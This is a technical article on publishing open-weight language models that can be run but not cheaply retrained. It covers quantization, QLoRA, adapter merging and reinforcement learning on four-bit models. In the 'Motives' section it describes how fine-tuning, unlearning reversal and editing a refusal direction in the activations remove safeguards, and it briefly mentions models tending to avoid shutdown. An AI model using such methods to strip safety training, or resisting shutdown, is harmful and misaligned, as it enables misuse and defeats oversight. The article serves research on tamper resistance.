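# Publishing model weights that can be run but not trained

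## What running a model needs and what training it needs

Some companies that build large AI models keep them on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Others let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls these models open-weight. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. They can also change what it does by training it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) notes that this often costs a fraction of what the original training cost.

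Some developers and researchers would like to publish a model that anyone can run but nobody can cheaply retrain, for example to remove its refusals of harmful requests. This is difficult because running and training use the same weights and much of the same arithmetic.

### The forward pass

A language model consists of a program and its weights. The program is fairly short, and its general design is public knowledge. It is a stack of similar layers, each of which multiplies its input by large grids of weights (matrices) and passes the result to the next layer. The weight file stores each matrix under a name, and a small configuration file gives the matrix sizes and the number of layers. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes.

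Developers usually release a model's weights without the training data or training program. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore prefers "open-weight" to "open source" for most such releases. These omissions do little to stop further training, though. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), code for running and fine-tuning a downloadable model usually comes with the weights or is straightforward to write.

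The forward pass computes a model's output from its input. For example, if the weights are 0.53, -0.25, 0.08 and -0.98 and the inputs are 1, 2, 0 and -1, the forward pass multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 0.53 - 0.50 + 0 + 0.98 = 1.01. A real layer computes thousands of these sums in parallel, each with different weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A program that only runs the model can overwrite the activations once the next layer has used them.

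### The backward pass and activation memory

Now suppose the right output was 1.51. The model's output was 0.5 too low, so the squared error, the usual measure, is 0.25. To improve the weights, a trainer needs to know how the error would change if each weight changed a little. This slope is twice the difference between output and target (here 2 × -0.5 = -1), multiplied by the input that the weight acted on. The four slopes are therefore -1, -2, 0 and 1. This list is the gradient, and computing it is called the backward pass. If the trainer subtracts one hundredth of each slope from its weight, the weights become 0.54, -0.23, 0.08 and -0.99, and the output rises from 1.01 to 1.07. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

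Computing a weight's slope requires that weight's input. In a model with many layers, each layer's input is the activation from the layer below. The backward pass starts from the error at the end and works back to the first layer, using each layer's activations again. Training therefore has to store activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, while inference (running the finished model) can discard them as it goes. The memory for stored activations grows with the number of layers, the length of the text and the number of texts in a batch. Training also needs memory for one gradient value per weight and, with the common optimizers, for some running statistics per weight.

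Training also takes more time than running a model. Sakamoto and colleagues put ordinary training at about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), two of them in the forward pass. When they timed a small unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, the steps that training adds took 2.7 times as long as the forward pass. A trainer who runs short of memory can use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. This takes longer, because recomputing each activation once raises the six operations to eight.

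Anyone with the weights and a readable program for the forward pass has what training needs without the developer's help, because standard software automatically derives the backward pass from that program. A developer who wants to allow only the forward pass must therefore either withhold something that training needs but the forward pass doesn't, or make the backward pass require much more computing resources. For example, the forward pass can largely do without the exact value of each weight.

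### Quantization

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, such as -8 to 7. To fit the four weights above into this range, we divide the largest absolute value among them, 0.98, by 7, which gives a step of 0.14. We then divide each weight by the step and round to the nearest whole number. The file stores the whole numbers and the step, and the program multiplies each whole number by the step when it needs the weights.

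| Original weight | Stored as | Read back as | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 4 | 0.56 | +0.03 |
| -0.25 | -2 | -0.28 | -0.03 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.14 | +0.06 |
| -0.98 | -7 | -0.98 | 0 |

The four weights took 64 bits at 16 bits each. They now take 16 bits in total, plus the bits for the step, which in practice a larger group of weights shares.

This rounding discards each weight's position within its interval. Every weight between 0.49 and 0.63 becomes a 4, so 0.53 and 0.61 are stored identically. Converting the file back to a 16-bit format, which practitioners call upcasting, turns each 4 into 0.56, whatever the original weight was.

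Rounding affects the model's behaviour much less. With the same input as before, the rounded weights give 0.56 - 0.56 + 0 + 0.98 = 0.98, where the originals gave 1.01. In a large model, many such errors partly cancel out. Chan and colleagues describe quantization as a way to save memory and computation while retaining performance.

The gradient can still be computed too, because its formula uses the output, the target and the inputs, which are all still available. Against the target of 1.51, the rounded weights have slopes of -1.06, -2.12, 0 and 1.06. The same small step as before moves the weights to about 0.571, -0.259, 0.14 and -0.991. If the trainer then rounds them to the nearest multiple of 0.14, they return to the integers 4, -2, 1 and -7, and the whole update is lost. Training from a quantized file is therefore possible as long as the trainer keeps the changes in higher precision.

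A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) is one place to keep them. The trainer freezes a weight matrix and adds two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. The layer's output is the sum of the frozen matrix's result and the pair's result, and training changes only the pair. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a pair of rank 16 (4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096) has 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. Chan and colleagues report that LoRA reduced the number of trained values for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, by four orders of magnitude and appeared to perform on a par with training all of them. LoRA reduces memory use because the trainer needs gradients and optimizer statistics only for the pair. The backward pass must still go through every layer, as Sakamoto and colleagues stress, so activation memory remains a burden. But the frozen matrix is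 only used in the computation and never updated, so it can stay rounded to four bits, which is the idea behind QLoRA.

### Four forms of release

The attempts so far fall into four groups, according to what the developer holds back.

A developer can publish only the quantized weights and keep the precise ones private. Users can then see the model's complete structure and compute gradients through it, and they lack only the digits that rounding removed.

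Rewritten weights may have full precision and be openly readable, but they differ from the numbers that training produced. The developer has transformed them, or replaced whole parts of the model, so that the output stays the same or nearly the same while fine-tuning becomes unstable, slow or memory-intensive. Apple's DLR-Lock, for example, replaces part of each layer with a long chain of thin layers, which multiplies the activations that a trainer must store. With rewritten weights, the user lacks the model's original, easy-to-train form.

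A compiled model is a program or file for one type of hardware. The user can run it, but it lacks the readable description that standard software uses to derive a backward pass, much as a shipped application lacks its source code. The weights are still somewhere inside it, because the processor needs them.

The last option is to seal the weights in hardware, so that the user never holds them in readable form. The developer encrypts the weights, and the key goes only to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before the key is released, the processor must supply remote attestation, a signed proof of which code is running inside that area.

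The protection these measures offer depends on different assumptions. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, compared several of them for a related purpose, making a downloaded model refuse to work without the owner's permission. Software obfuscation, which is used in both rewritten and compiled releases, adds almost no computation, but they found no provable guarantee for it and expect a determined reverse engineer to defeat it. Trusted hardware gives stronger control, as long as the manufacturer has built it correctly and it leaks nothing through side channels such as timing. They also considered fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its security rests on standard mathematical assumptions alone, but it slows computation by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 100,000, which rules it out for large language models for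 now.

### Motives

Most of the literature starts from misuse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that open weights differ from other models because users can modify them at will and use them without oversight, and nobody can recall the copies. They cite thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified image models that have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Tse and colleagues point out that a harmful version needs to be made only once, because its maker can pass it on to any number of others.

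Casper and colleagues write that anyone with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that protection against tampering can therefore at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough.

One reason to doubt that blocking fine-tuning is the right target is that hosted models can be attacked the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a fine-tuning attack that worked on Meta's downloadable Llama-2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service. Restricting weights therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved. Hosted fine-tuning is still easier to control, since nobody can monitor the use of a downloaded file or revoke access to it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a middle stage between access to a running model and access to its weights, because a host can do both.

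The second doubt seems more serious. Fine-tuning is only one way to remove a refusal. Thinking Machines, which itself publishes open-weight models, points to research in which refusals depended on a single direction in a model's activations. Someone who can read and edit those activations can suppress that direction without training, using only forward passes. Clever prompts sometimes get the same result. A model that resists fine-tuning but exposes its activations would still be vulnerable to these attacks. Fine-tuning can, however, give a model new skills or knowledge, which prompts mostly cannot.

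Preventing training also hinders honest users. Chan and colleagues mention groups who adapt models to minority languages that no central developer would serve, and researchers who need to fine-tune a model to learn how it works. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals required access to the weights.

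A second motive is commercial control. Cheng and colleagues complain that a developer who publishes weights has no lasting way to earn money from them, and Sakamoto and colleagues add that a licence offers legal protection without technical enforcement. Cheng and colleagues want a model to circulate as freely as a compiled program but give good answers only when the user presents a permission token for each request. They show that a check wrapped around the model ("if the token is valid, answer") fails because anyone with the file can find and delete it, so the protection has to be part of the computation itself. They also prove that even then no scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers, because enough answers suffice to rebuild the model.

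A possible third motive is to publish a model that only answers questions, in a form that nobody can train into an agent that pursues its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, sets out a plan for a "Scientist AI" that is non-agentic by design, and his organisation LawZero describes a predictor whose training gives it no incentive to influence what happens next. But no developer or author appears to have proposed an untrainable release for this purpose. The closest work is *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which studies how easily open-weight models can be steered towards or away from behaviour that would serve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. It mentions resistance to fine-tuning as an idea, but focuses mainly on misuse by people.

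The gap may exist because Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework, since they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. An untrainable release would stop someone from reinforcing agentic behaviour through training, but a programmer could still put a question-answering model in a loop, let it call other software and feed the results back to it. This already produces something agent-like without changing any weights.

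### A yardstick

Comparing releases as different as these requires a common measure of how much harder training has become. Sakamoto and colleagues provide one in their definition of model locking, which means changing a model before release so that adapting it costs more while running it costs about the same. The definition has two conditions.

The first condition is that the locked model stays useful. On every task, its error must stay below the original model's error plus a small tolerance, ε. Without this condition, locking would be trivial, because a ruined model is also hard to adapt.

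The second concerns cost. Pick any new task and any target level of performance p on it. Let C(original → p) be the cheapest way to bring the original model up to that level, and C(locked → p) the cheapest way to bring the locked one there. Then the lock must satisfy

C(locked → p) ≥ κ × C(original → p),

where κ, the locking factor, is greater than 1. The unit is GPU-hours, hours of work on the graphics processors that train AI models. If adapting the original takes ten GPU-hours and κ is 5, adapting the locked model takes at least fifty. The cost includes failed attempts: if the adversary has to try twenty learning rates before one works, all twenty count.

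Sakamoto and colleagues assume an adversary who has the published weights, knows exactly which method the developer used, and lacks only the developer's private information, such as random choices made along the way. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It rules out many tricks that seem clever. Suppose a model multiplies a number first by 0.5 and then by 2. The developer can publish 0.005 and 200 instead. The output is the same, but a tiny training step on the first weight now has a hundred times the effect it had before, so ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable. An adversary who knows the trick can find the unbalanced pairs, rebalance them with very little computation and train as usual, so the locking factor is practically 1.

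The adversary's budget is capped far below the cost of pretraining an equivalent model from scratch or distilling one, which means training a new model to imitate the locked model's outputs. No lock can stop an adversary who can afford distillation, because distillation needs only those outputs, and anyone can get them by running the model. The developer's budget has no such cap, because one expensive locking job covers every copy.

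The measure has some weaknesses in practice. C(locked → p) is the compute needed by the most efficient attack that exists, but an experiment can only measure attacks that somebody thought to try, so a better attack can lower a reported factor later. GPU-hours also leave out human labour, which may be most of the effort when someone must first take apart a compiled file. Finally, κ compares single adaptations, but Sakamoto and colleagues note that one adversary could recover an unlocked model and share it with everybody else. The group would then need the extra compute only once, and every later adaptation would take as little compute as if the model had never been locked.

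## QLoRA: training adapters on a frozen four-bit model

A release of only four-bit weights withholds less than the other forms do, and QLoRA, a training method, doesn't need the missing precision. It keeps the rounded weights frozen and trains a LoRA adapter alongside them. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and reported that existing quantization methods worked for running a model but broke down in training.

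### The gradient through a frozen layer

Training changes only the adapter, whose numbers have 16 bits, so rounding doesn't erase small updates as it did in the earlier example with four weights.

One weight is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose its original value was 0.53 and the file stores it as 0.56. The input is 2 and the target is 1.42. The adapter consists of two numbers, a = 0.1 and b = 0, and the layer adds their product to the stored weight:

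output = input × (0.56 + a × b) = 2 × (0.56 + 0) = 1.12

The output is 0.30 too low, so the squared error is 0.09. Because b starts at zero, the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the quantized one. The trainer now needs the slope for b:

slope for b = 2 × (output − target) × input × a = 2 × (−0.30) × 2 × 0.1 = −0.12

The slope for a has the same form with b in place of a, so it is zero in the first step, when b is still 0. With a learning rate of 1, the trainer subtracts the whole slope, and b becomes 0.12. The output rises to 2 × (0.56 + 0.012) = 1.144, and the squared error falls to about 0.076. A second step changes both a and b and reduces the error to about 0.037.

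The layer below has an adapter of its own, and its trainer needs to know how the error depends on what that layer passes up. This is the slope for the input:

slope for the input = 2 × (output − target) × (0.56 + a × b) = −0.60 × 0.56 = −0.336

Here the backward pass uses the frozen weight only as a multiplier. It multiplies by the stored 0.56 and never uses the original 0.53. The trainer also doesn't need to compute the slope for the frozen weight, because that weight won't change.

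The rounding error still changes the model from which training starts. The layer needs a total weight of 0.71 to hit the target exactly, and the adapter learns the difference between that and the frozen weight. It has to add 0.15 to the rounded weight of 0.56, and would have had to add 0.18 to the original 0.53. In a real layer, the adapter has far fewer numbers than the frozen matrix, so it can't correct each rounding error separately. It only has to correct their combined effect on the outputs that matter for the training data.

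QLoRA rounds the model's weights once, before training, so gradients don't have to pass through the rounding step. They do when someone updates low-bit weights directly, as in training below two bits. Rounding is a staircase function with zero slope on every step, so a gradient that passes through it disappears. The usual remedy, which QLoRA doesn't need, is the straight-through estimator, a rule that treats rounding as if it had slope one.

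### The parts of QLoRA

A QLoRA layer stores its frozen weights in four bits and calculates in 16. For each multiplication, the software converts the stored weights to a 16-bit format, multiplies, and adds the adapter's result. Programs that only run a four-bit model commonly do the same conversion, because general multiplication routines need both inputs in the same number format (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models*). A developer who ships four-bit weights with a normal inference program has therefore already shipped the conversion QLoRA relies on.

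Dettmers and colleagues added three techniques to save memory or preserve accuracy. The best known is a number format called 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. Four bits can represent sixteen values, which the example in the previous section spaced evenly. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so even spacing wastes some values on ranges that contain few weights. NF4 spaces its values so that each one stands for roughly the same number of weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the values are roughly −1, −0.70, −0.53, −0.39, −0.28, −0.18, −0.09, 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.56, 0.72 and 1. The gaps are about 0.08 near zero and up to 0.30 at the ends.

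To store the four weights from before, the software divides them by the largest absolute value, 0.98, picks the nearest NF4 value for each, and multiplies by 0.98 when it reads them back.

| Original weight | Read back, even spacing | Read back, NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.551 |
| -0.25 | -0.28 | -0.279 |
| 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.078 |
| -0.98 | -0.98 | -0.98 |

Small weights benefit most from NF4. Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, across a range of models with up to 13 billion weights. It averaged 34.34 with four-bit integers, 29.48 with the better of two ordinary four-bit floating-point formats, and 27.41 with NF4.

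The second technique, double quantization, compresses the scales. Each block of 64 weights has its own 32-bit scale, like the 0.98 above, so an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 63 others in its block. These scales add half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues rounded them to eight bits, in groups of 256 that share a further 32-bit scale. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion weights.

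Memory use jumps when a batch contains a long text, which can crash a run that almost fits on a GPU. Paged optimizers help prevent this by moving the optimizer's statistics to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs out, and returning them when the next update needs them. Without paging, a model with 33 billion weights did not quite fit on a 24 GB card. Dettmers and colleagues found that paging did not slow training for a 65-billion-weight model at a batch size of 16, but they did not measure in general when it does.

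### The experiments of 2023

QLoRA's main example was LLaMA, the family of models that Meta had released earlier that year. Ordinary 16-bit training of the 65-billion-weight version took more than 780 GB of GPU memory. That is 12 bytes per weight, which is consistent with two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's statistics. With QLoRA, the same model needed less than 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional GPU.

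The QLoRA paper also breaks down the memory used to train the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on one text at a time. The four-bit base model took 5,048 MB and the adapters 26 MB. The gradients passed between layers in the backward pass took another 567 MB, or 18 MB per text with gradient checkpointing. Adapters added so little memory that every linear layer could have one. This was necessary, because the standard practice of putting adapters on only some of the attention matrices did not match full training.

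The QLoRA paper then tested whether training on rounded weights gave worse models. On models small enough to train in full, it compared QLoRA with full 16-bit training and a 16-bit adapter, using instruction-following tasks scored by how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. Google's T5 with 3 billion weights scored 54.3 after full training (54.9 when the training was repeated for the paper), 55.4 with the 16-bit adapter and 55.3 with QLoRA. At 11 billion weights, the scores were 62.0, 60.7 and 60.9, so the adapters fell slightly behind full training. Rounding the weights made no visible difference to the adapters' scores at either size.

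The QLoRA paper trained adapters on two instruction datasets for LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion weights and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.0 percent with a 16-bit base model, 53.1 with NF4, and 52.2 with an ordinary four-bit floating-point format.

QLoRA drew attention for a family of chatbots called Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues trained on 9,209 examples from a public collection of conversations. Training the largest took 24 hours on one GPU, and the 33-billion-weight version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts, the largest Guanaco reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score, plus or minus 4.4 points. It scored 62.2 percent on MMLU, against 63.4 for LLaMA before any tuning, so the training had changed how the model conversed without measurably adding to its knowledge.

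The QLoRA paper is fairly open about the limits of this evidence. It doesn't compare QLoRA with full 16-bit training at 33 or 65 billion weights, because that would have cost too much. It calls the chatbot benchmarks of the time untrustworthy, and its own figures support this. GPT-4 agreed only weakly with human raters on individual answers, favoured whichever answer came first, and rated its own answers much higher than people did. All the training was supervised, meaning that the model learned to imitate given answers. The experiments included no base model below four bits, although the paper suggests that three might work.

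They also noted that fine-tuning is a dual-use technology, and researchers have since found that cheap adapters can undo a chat model's safety training.

QLoRA has been a standard method ever since. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026), for example, used it to adapt three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to Nepali written in Latin letters, with 9,000 training examples and two 16 GB T4 cards, a type NVIDIA launched in 2018. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) used it to teach a language model to describe what proteins do.

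All of these people started with 16-bit weights and rounded them themselves to save memory. Someone who downloads a model that exists only in four bits is in nearly the same position, because QLoRA doesn't use the original weights after rounding. The difference matters afterwards, when the trainer wants to merge the adapter into the model.

### Merging the adapter

A separate adapter adds some computation each time the model runs. With an ordinary LoRA, the trainer removes this extra work by adding the product of the two thin matrices to the big matrix. After QLoRA, the four-bit format can't represent that sum exactly. In the single-weight example, the total after one step was 0.56 + 0.012 = 0.572, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.14 gives 0.56 again, which erases the change made by training. If training had continued until the total reached 0.71, rounding would give 0.70 and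 keep most of the change. The trainer can therefore store the merged model in 16 bits, which makes it four times as large, or round it back to four bits and lose some of the effect of training.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *QA-LoRA*, a paper from Huawei, measured the loss and proposed a way around it. They store each weight as a scale times a whole number plus an offset, with each group of 32 neighbouring weights sharing one scale and offset. They restrict the adapter so that it adds the same amount to every weight in a group. Suppose four weights in a group are 0.56, −0.28, 0.14 and −0.98, stored as the whole numbers 4, −2, 1 and −7 with a scale of 0.14 and an offset of 0. If the adapter adds 0.05 to each, they become 0.61, −0.23, 0.19 and −0.93, and only the stored offset changes, to 0.05. The merged model therefore stays in four bits and needs no second rounding.

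The restriction makes the adapter coarser, since it can no longer treat the weights within a group differently. Xu and colleagues first treated each column of the matrix as one group, and accuracy dropped sharply. Smaller groups solved this. The MMLU scores below, in percent, are for LLaMA models they trained on one instruction dataset.

| Version of the trained model | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
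| QLoRA, result kept in 16 bits | 38.4 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| QLoRA, merged and rounded to 4 bits | 36.0 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 63.0 |
| QA-LoRA, 4 bits throughout | 39.4 | 49.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

The second rounding lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the smallest model and by 0.6 or less on the others. The loss was larger at lower precision. When rounded to two bits, the 7-billion-weight model fell to 25.8 percent, about what guessing among four answers would give, and QA-LoRA scored only 27.5. QA-LoRA also trained faster. On the same older GPU, 10,000 steps on the smallest model took 21.5 hours instead of 40, mainly because NVIDIA's software handles four-bit integers faster than NF4.

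Many trainers avoid the problem by keeping the adapter separate. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), researchers merged their adapters after each stage of training when the base model was in 16 bits. For their one four-bit model, which had 8 billion weights, they trained the same separate adapter through all stages. Merging makes a model more convenient and faster to run, but the difficulty of merging does little to protect a four-bit release, because an adapter is a small file that its maker can pass on to anyone who has the same base model.

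### Reinforcement learning on quantized models

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score a model's attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs examples of the desired behaviour. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely to teach models to solve hard problems and to act as agents. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to the same problem and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6.

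Rounding could do more harm here than in supervised training, because the model has to produce its own training data. A quantized model that solves fewer problems at the start gets fewer successes to learn from.

Kumar, Xu and colleagues tested this on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025). They trained each model on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on questions from five other sets. A correct answer earned 1 point and proper formatting another 0.1, so the highest possible average was 1.1.

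| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-precision base model) | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| All weights in full precision | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| QLoRA on a 4-bit model | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Full precision, then rounded to 4-bit NF4 | 0.223 | 0.369 | 0.527 | 0.581 |
| 8-bit weights, straight-through estimator | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |

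QLoRA achieved about half of the gain from full-precision training on the smallest model, 83 percent at 1.7 billion weights, practically all of it at 4 billion and 69 percent at 8 billion. On the largest model, training in full precision and rounding afterwards worked better than QLoRA, but someone who has only the four-bit file cannot do this. On these numbers, withholding the precise weights of the 8-billion-weight model would reduce a trainer's gain from 0.121 points to 0.083.

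The straight-through estimator, which rounded the weights to eight bits before each forward pass while training them, did worst on all but the smallest model. At 4 billion weights, the trained model scored slightly below the untrained one. Kumar and colleagues suspect the cause was suddenly introducing rounding in the middle of reinforcement learning. They leave open whether a model that had already adapted to rounding through quantization-aware training would have done better.

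I would not rely on the exact percentages. Kumar and colleagues give no error margins, and QLoRA ran with a learning rate a hundred times higher than full-precision training because it would not learn otherwise. Cutting the answer limit from 1,024 tokens to 512 also lowered the fully trained 8-billion-weight model's score from 0.594 to 0.540, a bigger drop than QLoRA caused.

Researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and two other universities had reported a more favourable result a month earlier in *QeRL* (2025). They used NVFP4, a four-bit format that NVIDIA's recent GPUs support directly, with a separate scale for every 16 weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored 76.3 percent before training. After reinforcement learning it scored 91.2 with full training, 88.1 with a 16-bit adapter, 85.0 with an NF4 adapter and 88.5 with an NVFP4 adapter. The team's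 full method reached 90.8.

That method adds random noise to the weights and reduces it as training goes on. The idea came from the observation that small rounding errors in the weights make the model slightly less certain of the next word, so it tries a wider range of solutions. This can help in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by finding approaches that work, but the errors only hinder supervised training, where the model should imitate given answers closely. The evidence that noise helps is mixed. On harder problems, it raised the average over four competition-style tests from 41.4 to 45.6 for a 32-billion-weight model, close to the 46.2 of full training, but lowered it from 37.0 to 36.4 for the 7-billion-weight model. Some of these tests are small (the AIME competition has 30 questions a year), so differences of a point or two mean little.

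The two studies disagree less than it seems. Kumar and colleagues used NF4, which also did no better than a 16-bit adapter in the *QeRL* experiments and did worse at 7 billion weights. In both studies, full 16-bit training did better or about as well. *QeRL* adds evidence that a suitable format closes most of the gap and makes the hardware cheaper. It reports the first reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-weight model on a single 80 GB H100, although the team used eight such cards for the models they evaluated. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the activations have four bits too.

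The *QeRL* timings also allow a rough estimate of the locking factor κ, the ratio of adaptation costs that Sakamoto and colleagues proposed. With NF4, reinforcement learning ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of a 16-bit adapter, so each step took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. NF4 is slower because the GPU has to look up each weight's value in a table before it can multiply. With NVFP4, steps were 1.2 to 1.5 times faster than in 16 bits. A trainer can also avoid repeated NF4 lookups by converting the weights to 16 bits once and keeping them that way, but this takes more memory. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) aims to speed up the lookup itself.

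By these figures, κ is near 1 for any performance that the four-bit model can reach, but they don't cover performance beyond that. For example, nobody has shown how much more training a four-bit copy of Kumar and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model would need to reach 0.594, or whether any amount would be enough.

### Training agents

The gradient passes through the frozen layer in the same way for any training target, whether a Nepali sentence or a call to a search engine. People also use QLoRA to train agents.

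*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) started from 1,308 successful dialogues in which an agent had used software tools for a user. It turned these into 25,511 examples, one for each step the agent took, with everything before that step as the input, and used them to train adapters on three four-bit models of 3 and 7 billion weights. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 4 E4B, in under an hour on one GPU, to plan which tools to use. The four-bit version scored 3.74 for the quality of its plans, against 3.78 for the eight-bit version, and 0.642 against 0.617 on a measure of correct choices.

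Most of this is supervised training, in which a small model copies the steps of a successful agent. It shows that a four-bit model can learn the format and routine of tool use. There is little evidence on whether such a model can become good at long tasks that it has to work out for itself. The measurements by Kumar and colleagues and in *QeRL* cover only mathematics, where the model writes one answer and a program checks it. An agent works through many rounds, each of which adds to the text that the model must process, so generating attempts takes longer and activations take more memory. *ToolBrain* (2025), which presents a program for training tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, describes this burden and offers QLoRA as one way to reduce it. Its main test was an agent that searches email.

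Verma (2026), in *What Broke &amp; Why*, gives a practitioner's account of such training on one or a few GPUs. Many of the failures it describes had nothing to do with rounding. In one run the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and in another a search agent's behaviour collapsed at step 30. Rounding did cause one failure, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The quantizer changed which experts the model picked while generating text. None of the models in the experiments by Dettmers, Xu, Kumar and the *QeRL* team have this design, but many of the largest open-weight models do, so the finding that four-bit quantization does little harm may not fully apply to them.

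Those experiments also stopped at 65 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB in four bits, before counting the extra memory needed for training, and no single card holds that much. Training it therefore requires a server with many GPUs, but so does running it.

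## gpt-oss and other models published only in low precision

In August 2025 OpenAI published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and released most of their weights only in a four-bit format called MXFP4. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Most of the trainers in the previous section had precise weights and rounded them to save memory, but users of gpt-oss never had precise versions of the four-bit weights.

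Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion weights and uses about 5.1 billion of them to process each token. In each layer, a router picks four of 128 experts for each token. The experts hold 114.7 billion of the weights, and OpenAI published only these in MXFP4. The other weights appear to have 16 bits each, since 114.7 billion weights at 4.25 bits plus 2.1 billion at 16 bits come to about 65 GB, which matches the published file size. If all the weights had 16 bits, the file would be 234 GB.

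OpenAI rounded the expert weights to MXFP4 before post-training, the last stage of training, which taught the models to reason, follow instructions and use tools. A user who compresses a finished model rounds the weights after this stage. OpenAI also ran its published evaluations in MXFP4.

Low-bit training normally keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights, and rounds it again for each forward pass. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement for the family of formats that includes MXFP4. If OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss this way, its master weights contain digits that the release lacks, but the forward pass didn't use those digits, so the public has the same numbers that OpenAI tuned and tested.

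### The MXFP4 format

MXFP4 is part of an open standard that Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm support. It stores each weight in four bits, one for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, so a weight can take the values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 (*CertiSum*, 2026). The largest value is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, which is far too narrow a range for a whole matrix. Each block of 32 neighbouring weights therefore shares a scale, and the program multiplies each stored value by that scale.

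The scale takes eight bits and is always a power of two, such as 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5. *MXCode* (2026) gives a formula for the storage cost:

bits per weight = bits per element + bits per scale / block size = 4 + 8/32 = 4.25

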